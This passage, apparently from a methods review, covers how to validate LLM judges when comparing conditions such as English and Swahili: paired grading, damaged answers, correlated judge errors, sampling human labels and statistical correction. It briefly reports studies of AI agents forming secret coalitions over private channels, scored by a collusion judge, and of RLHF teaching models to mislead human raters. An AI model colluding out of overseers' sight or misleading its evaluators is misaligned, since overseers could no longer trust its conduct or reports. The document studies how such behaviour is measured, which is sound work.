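An evaluator who can't find enough Swahili speakers can look for uneven grading by having the judge grade the same content under both conditions, damaging good answers to check whether the judge scores them lower, or comparing several judges. Grading may still be uneven if these checks find nothing, because edited answers differ from the ones models write and several judges can make the same mistake.

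### The same content under two conditions

When a judge grades the same answers in two languages, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the size of the false gap depends on which answers the evaluator chooses. Suppose an evaluator accurately translates 1,000 English answers into Swahili. The judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in English and 60% in Swahili, and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers in both. If 100 of the answers are unsafe, the judge flags 135 in English and 105 in Swahili, a false gap of 3 percentage points. If 400 are unsafe, it flags 390 in English and 270 in Swahili, a gap of 12 points. The test answers should therefore resemble those in the study.

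Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so the evaluator should count the verdicts that change in each direction, as Yin did. Those counts wouldn't show which verdicts were right, and they wouldn't include an unsafe answer that the judge misses in both languages.

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, used this kind of test to study whether models write differently to women and men. They gave models pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender, such as a message asking a female or a male coworker to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o then compared the two messages on 19 qualities, including affection, directness and appeals to logic. All the models tended to write more warmly to women and more directly to men. The total gender gap was the sum of the sizes of the 19 average differences.

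In one experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote the messages in 15 languages besides English. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them into English, and GPT-4o judged them again. Some of the results were:

| Language | Correlation between the two sets of 19 differences | Change in the total gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.99 | 11% |
| Hungarian | 0.98 | 1% |
| Chinese | 0.97 | 6% |
| Slovak | 0.94 | 20% |
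| Vietnamese | 0.92 | 52% |
| Khmer | 0.90 | 4% |

The correlation compares only the order of the 19 differences, so it would be perfect even if the judge doubled every difference in one language. The high values support the claim that the same stereotypes appear in each language, but not a comparison of how large the gap is in Vietnamese and in Italian. Pauli and colleagues advise caution about such results. The test also can't detect a judge that is more generous in Vietnamese overall, because both messages in a pair are in the same language and a shift that affects both scores equally cancels out in the difference.

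The same method works for other conditions. Pauli and colleagues replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and got almost the same 19 differences, so GPT-4o wasn't just reacting to those words. To test whether length affects the grader, an evaluator could put the same misbehaviour in a short transcript and in one padded with harmless steps.

Researchers may also have to change judges partway through a study, and regrading old answers with the new judge can show whether it scores them differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Regrading 20 essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes in that study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

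### Is the content really the same?

Edits that look harmless can change the correct verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to lengthen scientific claims without changing their meaning. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In one batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most of the human annotators thought 31 made a stronger or weaker claim than the original. Changing the model's instructions didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected such phrases reduced the number to 5 of 46. Without the annotators, the researchers might have blamed the judges for reacting to a real change.

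Results on translated answers also may not carry over to answers that a model writes in another language, because the content can differ. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, had eight models answer 600 questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. When the models had to choose a course of action, they recommended confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in twelve other languages, a difference that translating the English answers would not have shown.

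Pauli and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the model's own Vietnamese into English. But a translator can turn a garbled answer into a usable one, or lose the tone that the judge is supposed to measure, so the large change in Vietnamese could come from the judge or from the translation. Repeating the test with a different translator would help separate the two effects.

### Damaging good answers

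If an evaluator deletes an essential step from a correct answer, the result is known to be worse without a human label. Mohammadi's inserted faults and KC's altered numbers, described earlier, are examples of this method. To compare conditions, the evaluator damages answers in the same way in each and measures how often the judge detects the damage. The evaluator also runs the judge on the undamaged originals to measure its false-alarm rate.

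If the judge detects the damage in 80% of English answers and 60% of Swahili ones, its sensitivity to that damage is about 20 points lower in Swahili. The uncertainty in this estimate would be about 9 points either way with 200 damaged answers in each language, and less than 3 points with 2,000. Extra damaged answers are easy to make.

Chen and colleagues show why it isn't enough to test whether a judge is stable. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits changed only the format, the style or the word order. Others made the claim too broad, for example by changing "some" to "all", or too confident, for example by deleting "may". Three people checked which edits had really changed the claim. The researchers then set a cutoff on each judge's scores so that at least 90% of its verdicts survived the harmless edits:

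| Judge | Verdict unchanged after a harmless edit | Verdict changed after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| **Average** | **94.5%** | **31.9%** |

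A test of stability alone would have ranked Llama 4 Scout tied for first with one other judge, but it was stable only because it hardly ever changed its verdict about anything. The judges were all small or cheap models, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones. Some judges may also have detected a change without lowering their score enough to cross the cutoff.

The judges' sensitivity also depended on the kind of damage. On average, they responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. If one prompt makes a model generalise too widely and another makes it drop its hedges, these judges would catch overclaims about twice as often under the first prompt, even if they treated both prompts alike. A damage test is therefore most useful when it imitates the mistakes the model makes in each condition.

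This method still partly depends on people. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change a claim, because annotators didn't confirm the rest. Annotators confirmed only 26 of the 45 edits that turned a single observation into a general statement. If 15% of the edits change nothing, a perfect judge will respond to only 85% of them, and it will look worse in Swahili if that share is higher there. Deleting a sentence or altering a number is easier to do consistently across languages, but it tests a narrower range of mistakes.

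### What agreement between judges shows

If two judges give different yes-or-no labels to the same response, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of responses, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one judge is wrong on 10% or more. A low disagreement rate doesn't show that the error rates are low, because both judges can make the same mistake.

The same reasoning applies to a contrast. If judges A and B grade the same responses in two conditions, the true contrast cancels when we subtract one result from the other:

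A's contrast − B's contrast = change in A's bias − change in B's bias

Crayton's pipeline and a second model measured the same contrast as +9.3 and +2.3 points, so at least one of them was off by 3.5 points or more. If both had measured +9.3, their biases would have changed by the same amount between the two conditions, but that amount could be zero or the whole 9.3 points.

One of Won and Hu's findings held up under a second judge. They compared advice that models wrote in another language, then translated into English, with advice that models wrote in English while posing as native speakers of that language. GPT-4o judged that the advice from models posing as native speakers was less concrete and gave less practical guidance. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded the answers to 100 of the questions and agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of all five differences in style and seven of the eight differences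 in guidance. On answers that GPT-4o had written, the two judges agreed on 12 of the 13 differences, so GPT-4o's preference for its own writing probably doesn't explain the results.

The second judge makes it less likely that these differences are a quirk of GPT-4o. Both judges also read only English, which removes one source of uneven error. But only one of the two kinds of advice had been translated. If translated English sounds more formal, both judges could mistake this for a difference in how the models give advice.

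### Judges that make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges share their errors. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, and reference labels showed when they were wrong. The researchers converted the average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

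Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.206, so the panel was worth 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. On 400 pairs of responses, they also compared panels of stronger models:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
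| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from three companies didn't make the errors independent. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, a verdict they agree on is right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

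The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate it is. The small models added to the panel made different errors from the frontier models, but they also made more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest models.

Other evidence supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models and, according to Kohli, found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. The reason isn't clear, but when Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with a common reinforcement learning method, the correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly.

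In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At the measured correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong.

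An answer counts as wrong here if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators were divided. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. But the judges also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction". On items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items.

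Shared errors also affect tests of statistical significance. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but those votes aren't independent observations, so adding judges doesn't replace collecting more responses. In one category, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of simulated studies when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

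Researchers need reference labels to measure how strongly judges' errors correlate, because good judges also agree when they are right. Whether the judges' errors change in the same way between conditions matters most for a comparison, but neither Hossain and colleagues nor Kohli measured this. The judges' shared leniency towards lower-resource languages and juries' remaining sensitivity to apologies suggest that the errors do change in the same way.

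### When low agreement means little

Kappa, as earlier examples showed, can be low just because almost every response has the same label. Krippendorff's alpha can be low in the same way when numerical scores are close together, because it compares the disagreement between judges with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two judges' scores each contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Alpha is about 0.95 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, but about 0.15 if it is 0.3 points. The judges differ by about 0.8 points on average in both cases, but when the true scores are close together, that is nearly as much as chance would produce.

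In the automated coding audits by Slater and colleagues, the three judges had an alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 for the targets' behaviour but at most 0.15 for how realistic the audits were. Most of the average realism ratings were between 7.4 and 8.7 out of 10, and this lack of variation probably lowered alpha. An evaluator comparing two conditions should therefore report the average difference between the judges' scores as well as alpha.

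Measures of a single judge's reliability have a similar weakness. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists, then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's labels, about 5% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for labels with no errors. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. If a model's Swahili answers are all equally poor, a judge can look less reliable in Swahili without making more mistakes.

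### Models of a judge's severity and consistency

Statisticians who study exams have models that separate the quality of an answer from the habits of the person who marks it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied one of these to seven judges. The chance that a judge gives an answer of quality θ a rating of at least k is:

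P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here b_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of at least k, and a is how sharply its ratings separate better answers from worse ones. Choi and colleagues estimated a and b_k separately for the original instructions and for versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then measured how much the spread of quality within each rating varied between versions, and treated a variation below 0.10 as acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, the variation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini, and no judge was acceptable on every criterion.

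An evaluator could run this test in English and Swahili without any human labels to see whether trivial changes to the instructions matter more in one language. But the estimate of θ comes from the judge's own ratings, so a judge that consistently mistakes fluency for accuracy could pass. Choi and colleagues use human ratings to check whether a judge's ratings reflect the same differences in quality that people's do.

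Choi and colleagues also suggest that a reliability below 0.7 shows that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this measure of reliability, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers vary. Choi and colleagues' results fit that objection, since all seven judges, including some that did well on other criteria, fell below 0.7 when rating whether a chatbot's replies were understandable.

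*LLM Judges as Raters* uses a different model, the many-facet Rasch model, to estimate how severe each judge is. Leaving out a term for repeated runs, it is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k, θ the quality of the essay, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the marking criterion, and τ_k the difficulty of moving up from score k − 1 to k. Twelve judges each marked 977 Brazilian school essays three times. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so it doesn't measure severity.

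The study also used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Differences between essays, including their topics, accounted for about 60% of the variation, and differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 17%. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and 8% came from the same judge giving an essay different scores on different runs. Running a judge more often reduces only the variation between runs.

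The Rasch model can't determine how severe the judges are as a group. If we add the same amount to every θ and every α, the predicted scores don't change, so the essays could be better and the judges harsher than we thought. The study used human scores to set the zero point, and by that standard the judges were about 88 points too harsh on average. Without the human scores, a researcher would have to set the zero point at the average judge, which would completely hide this shared harshness. The 219-point range would stay the same, because it depends only on differences between the judges.

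The same problem arises when a researcher estimates each judge's severity separately in English and Swahili. The researcher can detect that one judge becomes harsher than another in Swahili. But if all the judges become 5 points harsher, the scores look the same as if the Swahili answers were 5 points worse. Including translated answers would separate the two explanations if the researcher could assume that translation preserves quality and that the judges treat translations like answers the model wrote in Swahili. Otherwise, the researcher needs reference labels for some of the answers the model wrote in Swahili.

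## How should human labels be collected to validate a comparison?

To check a reported difference between English and Swahili, researchers need enough human-labeled outputs in each language to estimate the judge's errors in that language. A sample that pools the languages gives an average error rate, but the distortion in the comparison depends on how the errors differ between them. Labels from only one language are even less useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the review of multilingual judges, describes a study that translated an English test into Arabic and kept the same judge, relying on evidence of its reliability in English.

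Researchers should also report the judge's errors separately for each condition. Crayton recommends publishing the numbers of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct passes under each prompt, with confidence intervals, because a single overall score can't replace them.

### Random samples and hard cases

Researchers often fill a validation sample with difficult outputs, because these reveal more mistakes per label. That is a good way to learn how a judge fails, but not how often. Crayton used both kinds of sample to check the pipeline that graded claims about invented films, cities and scientists. One sample deliberately included many ambiguous responses. The other took 48 responses for each prompt, eight from each model. The pipeline's precision, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, was:

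| Prompt | Hard sample | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 0.684 | 0.794 |
| Soft cue | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Neutral | 0.667 | 0.958 |
| Existence | 0.759 | 0.833 |
| Confidence | 0.625 | 0.800 |
| Authority | 0.633 | 0.966 |

The authority prompt has the second-lowest precision in the hard sample and the highest in the representative one. The order of the prompts is uncertain in both because the samples are small. For the neutral prompt, the 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.83 in the hard sample and 0.80 to 0.99 in the representative one. The reference labels came from a language model, but the choice of sample would affect precision estimates based on human labels in the same way.

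Precision can change even if the judge's error rates don't, because it depends on π, the share of sampled outputs that are truly positive:

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95% if half the outputs are positive, but 67% if a tenth are. Hard cases can also change the error rates themselves. Crayton's counts give a sensitivity of 97% in the representative sample and 66% in the hard one, with false-positive rates of 11% and 14%.

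The choice of sample can reverse the measured difference between conditions. By the reference labels, the authority prompt drew false claims 25 points more often than the existence prompt in the representative sample, but 5 points less often in the hard sample. Crayton therefore recommends estimating errors from a random or balanced sample drawn from both conditions, and keeping any set of hard cases separate.

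### Outputs that the judge passed

If people label only the outputs that a judge flagged, they will not find the bad behaviour that the judge missed. This approach finds most of the bad behaviour with few labels, but it causes a distortion that epidemiologists call verification bias. In medicine, the bias arises when doctors do a definitive examination mainly on patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely discover the cases that the test missed.

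The earlier invented example, in which the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in English and 60% in Swahili, shows how badly this can mislead:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flags | 135 | 127 |
| Truly unsafe among these | 90 (67%) | 84 (66%) |
| Answers the judge passes | 865 | 873 |
| Truly unsafe among these | 10 (1%) | 56 (6%) |

People who labelled every flagged answer would find the judge equally precise in both languages. They would also count 90 unsafe answers in English and 84 in Swahili, and conclude that the model was slightly safer in Swahili. The true numbers are 100 and 140. The human labels of StrongREJECT's flags, discussed earlier, have the same limitation.

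Labelling a random sample of all the answers would avoid this bias, but most of the labels would go to safe answers that the judge had passed. Researchers can save some work by sampling flagged and passed answers separately, then scaling each sample up to the group it came from. Suppose that in Swahili they label 100 of the 127 flagged answers and find 66 unsafe, and label 200 of the 873 passed answers and find 13 unsafe. Scaling up gives about 84 unsafe answers that were flagged and 57 that were passed, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is about 60%.

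If researchers forget to scale up, they will calculate the sensitivity as 66 out of 79, or 84%. The same mistake would raise the English figure from 90% to about 97%, so the gap between the languages would appear to be 13 points instead of 30.

The labels for passed answers also matter most for how precise the estimates are. If 13 of 200 sampled passed answers are unsafe, the total among all 873 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 94. The judge's sensitivity in Swahili could then be anywhere from 47% to 71%, even if the researchers knew exactly how many of its flags were right.

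### Labelling the same items in both conditions

If a study gives a model the same requests under two prompts, people should label both answers to each sampled request. The researchers can then calculate the difference between the prompts on these answers twice, once from the judge's labels and once from the human labels. Subtracting the human result from the judge's gives a direct estimate of the grading error in the comparison, with a confidence interval.

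Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed when some requests are hard to grade under either prompt. Suppose the judge mislabels 10% of answers under each prompt, as often in one direction as the other. With 300 unrelated requests per prompt, the estimated grading error would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. If the requests are paired and half the mistakes occur on both answers to the same request, in the same direction, those mistakes cancel and the uncertainty falls to about 3.6 points. Unpaired requests would need twice as many labels for the same precision.

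Researchers have to account for repeated questions when they calculate confidence intervals. Crayton's 300 pairs covered only 112 different questions because several models had answered the same ones. Two models' answers about the same invented film aren't independent evidence, so Crayton calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions.

Requests in different subjects can't be paired this way, and translated requests can be paired only if they still ask for the same thing. Where pairing isn't possible, researchers have to draw a larger random sample from each condition.

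### Hiding the judge's verdict

Annotators who can see the judge's verdict may accept it when they are unsure, which makes the judge look better than it is. This bias is a bigger problem for a comparison if annotators defer more in one condition than in the other. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of English answers and 20% of Swahili ones. If annotators accept a fifth of the English mistakes and three fifths of the Swahili ones, they will record an error rate of 8% in both languages.

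In the joint exercise by government institutes, annotators could see the grader's verdicts. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing and cross-checking in future. Annotators also shouldn't know which result the researchers expect. They will usually recognise an answer's language, but researchers can often hide which system prompt or model version produced the answer.

### How many labels are enough?

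A spot check of ten or fifty outputs can reveal a judge that is useless, but it can't rule out a difference in error rates large enough to matter. The table shows what a researcher could conclude from checks of different sizes, assuming random samples:

| Outputs checked in each condition | Highest error rate compatible with finding no errors | Uncertainty in the difference between error rates, if 10% are wrong in both |
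|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | ±26 points |
| 50 | 6% | ±12 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3 points |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the estimate of sensitivity uses only the truly positive outputs in the sample. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a sample of fifty will contain about five unsafe ones. A judge that catches all five could still have a true sensitivity of only 55%.

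Crayton's estimate of 292 responses without a false claim per prompt, mentioned earlier, follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two false-positive rates, f₁ and f₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many negative outputs in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

For rates of 20% and 30%, this gives 290. Detecting a difference between 5% and 7% would take about 2,200.

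Annotators have to label even more outputs than this, since they don't know in advance which ones are negative. In Crayton's representative sample, 38 of 48 responses to the soft cue contained no false claim, compared with 20 of 48 responses to the authority prompt. At those rates, collecting 292 negative cases would take about 370 labels for the soft cue and 700 for the authority prompt. Repeated questions would increase both numbers.

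Researchers don't always need this many labels. If a judge's scores differ by 40 points between conditions, a check with an uncertainty of 12 points may be enough to establish which condition is worse. Crayton advises deciding in advance how much grading error the conclusion can tolerate, then starting with a paired check large enough to settle the direction of the difference. Crayton's own paired check still required 2,400 labels, because two raters each labelled 300 responses under each of four prompts.

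### When the people are uneven too

Human labels can have the same problem as a judge's if annotators are stricter or less skilled in one condition. In the joint exercise, each institute labelled one to three languages. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds about the same prompt. The institutes also refined their definitions as they worked and added a "not applicable" label for awkward cases.

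What counted as a refusal also varied by language. According to Vij and colleagues, responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which speakers would find impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes answered a harmful request by describing legal alternatives, without saying that they wouldn't help. Suppose a model declines 30% of requests in both English and Japanese, but makes half of its Japanese refusals indirectly. Annotators who count only explicit refusals would report 30% in English and 15% in Japanese. Teams therefore need a common rule for what counts as a refusal, with examples of indirect refusals in each language.

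Teams given the same rule may not apply it equally strictly. In the exercise, people unexpectedly rated the models' English responses on privacy as less acceptable than those in some other languages. English was about 8% lower than the best-performing language for one model and 14% lower for the other. The models may have been less careful in English, but a stricter English team could have produced the same result.

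To separate these explanations, every team could label the same responses, translated into its own language. If one team rejected 20% of them and another 10%, the difference would have to come from the annotators or the translation. Bilingual annotators who label both languages would also help, if they read both equally well.

The review of multilingual judges recommends recording annotators' language competence, their subject expertise and the population they represent. Fluency alone may not be enough. For example, the Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the Canadian team judged the responses in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Annotators in Hong Kong could reasonably have reached different verdicts about what was legal.

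Training on human feedback can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) found. This is a serious problem for comparisons between versions of a model. Suppose two versions are both right 60% of the time, and people accept every right answer, but they also accept 10% of the old version's wrong answers and 30% of the new one's. Human labels would put the versions' accuracy at 64% and 72%. A judge that made no mistakes would report no improvement, and a researcher who trusted the human labels would wrongly conclude that the judge had missed one.

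Annotators need a way to check the answers, such as source documents, program tests or enough time to work through the problem themselves. Adding more annotators wouldn't correct the labels if the same wrong answers convinced all of them.

### Is the judge as good as another person?

When people disagree, a judge can't match all of them, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret by itself. A leave-one-human-out comparison uses human agreement as a benchmark. Researchers set one annotator aside, combine the others' labels, and measure how well the judge and that annotator each agree with the combined labels. They repeat this for each annotator and average the results.

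Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used this method in a study of whether AI agents working together form secret coalitions. GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5, using three different sets of instructions. Three people scored 36 of the transcripts without knowing which condition they came from. The table gives the average rank correlation with the other two annotators, where 1 means the same order:

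| Instructions | Judge | Excluded annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Medium | 0.424 | 0.662 |
| Complex | 0.573 | 0.528 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as an individual annotator did, because the confidence interval for each difference included zero. That conclusion is too strong for the medium instructions, where the judge's correlation was 0.24 lower, because a study of only 36 transcripts could easily have missed a real difference.

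The check also pools three conditions, with twelve transcripts from each. In the control condition, all the agents shared one public channel. In another, two of them also had a private channel, and in the third, the researchers told those two to pursue their joint interests. A judge could get a good overall correlation by giving high scores to the third condition, even if it couldn't rank the transcripts within any condition. The researchers also chose equal numbers of transcripts that the judge had scored low, medium and high, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be in a random sample.

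Across 19 models, adding a private channel without telling the models to collude raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 points. If the judge scored half a point higher than people would, but only on transcripts with private conversations, that bias alone could produce the rise. A rank correlation pooled over all three conditions is a poor way to detect such a bias. Comparing the judge's average score with the human average in each condition would be more informative, though twelve transcripts per condition may be too few to show whether the bias exists.

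#### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For each excluded annotator, the researcher counts how often the judge agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both. The judge beats the annotator if the data show, at a chosen level of significance, that:

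judge's share > annotator's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model instead of people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The results depended on what the judge had to assess. When scoring images of skin lesions, all the judges passed the test for features involving colour but did poorly on shape. When scoring summaries, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but passing for one quality is still weak evidence that a judge will pass for another.

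The original test works best when the same people label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases.

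One dataset had independently known answers, so the researchers could check whether the test picked the right judges. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Pooling labels can hide failures within particular groups. In another dataset, people from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, rated the safety of conversations. Four models passed when the test drew labels from everyone, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed when the labels came from Latinx annotators. Similarly, a judge could pass on a mixture of English and Swahili outputs but fail on the Swahili ones.

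Running either test separately in each condition is better, but differences between conditions may still come from the annotators rather than the judge. The original test is hard to pass when people disagree a lot, so a judge may fail in Swahili because the human labels are inconsistent. The newer test becomes easier to pass when people disagree, because its margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, random labels began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that it can't detect mistakes the judge shares with people, such as accepting the same convincing wrong answer.

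A judge can pass in both conditions and still distort the comparison, because neither test measures the direction of its errors. A judge that is wrong about 10% of answers in each language, as often as each annotator, would probably pass in both. But if it overcounts unsafe answers in one language and undercounts them in the other, the measured difference could be off by up to 20 points. Researchers can detect this with the labels they already have by subtracting the human rate of unsafe answers from the judge's rate in each language and comparing the results.

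## Can statistical correction recover the true difference?

A researcher who knows how often a judge errs in each condition can calculate the true difference from the measured rates. But the researcher usually has to estimate the error rates from a few human labels, and the corrected difference may then be less certain than one calculated from those labels alone. Using one condition's error rates to correct both requires fewer labels, but it can make the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

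### Working backwards from the error rates

The measured rate is the false-positive rate plus the judge's Youden index, J, times the true rate. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / J

In the English and Swahili example, the false-positive rate is 5% in both languages, and J is 0.85 in English and 0.55 in Swahili. The result depends on which error rates the researcher uses:

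| Error rates used | English | Swahili | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as measured) | 13.5% | 12.7% | −0.8 |
| Each language's own | 10.0% | 14.0% | +4.0 |
| English for both | 10.0% | 9.1% | −0.9 |
| Swahili for both | 15.5% | 14.0% | −1.5 |

Each language's own error rates recover the true difference exactly, but only because the example supplies them. A real study has to estimate them from a calibration set of human-labelled outputs. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues include that uncertainty in the corrected rate. For a measured rate m and a corrected rate p, the variance is approximately:

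variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / J²

Here n is the number of judged outputs, Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of truly positive and truly negative outputs in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers in each language and people label a separate random sample of 200 in each. About 28 of the 200 Swahili answers will be unsafe. The corrected Swahili rate of 14% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human-labeled answers, so having the judge grade more answers would hardly help. The corrected difference is +4 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +13.

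The researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and subtracting the share of unsafe answers that people found in English from the share they found in Swahili. That difference is uncertain by 6.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even if it grades an unlimited number of outputs. If only 10% of outputs are positive, both have to be above about 93%.

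None of the seven judges tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

The correction still works when the calibration set contains a different share of positives from the study, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. A researcher could therefore use an existing Swahili calibration set in which half the answers are unsafe. A set of unusually difficult answers wouldn't work, because the judge's error rates would differ.

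### Sharing error rates between conditions

If a researcher uses the same error rates for both conditions, the false-positive rate cancels in the subtraction:

corrected difference = measured difference / J

A shared correction can therefore enlarge a difference but can't change its sign, as long as J is positive. If uneven errors have reversed the difference, the correction leaves it reversed and makes it look bigger. Fiedler shows that this also holds beyond the Rogan-Gladen formula. A judge with even errors shrinks the true difference by a factor of J, so any method that corrects both conditions with one condition's labels has to divide by J to undo the shrinkage.

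The division also enlarges whatever part of the measured difference comes from uneven errors. Li's second proposition gives the error that remains after the correction:

remaining error = δ / J

Here δ is the distortion from uneven errors, and J comes from the condition that supplied the labels. In the example, δ is −4.2 points and J is 0.85 in English, so the remaining error is −4.9 points, slightly worse than the uncorrected error of −4.8. The correction enlarges the distortion much more when the judge is weaker. If J is 0.3, a 3-point distortion becomes a 10-point error.

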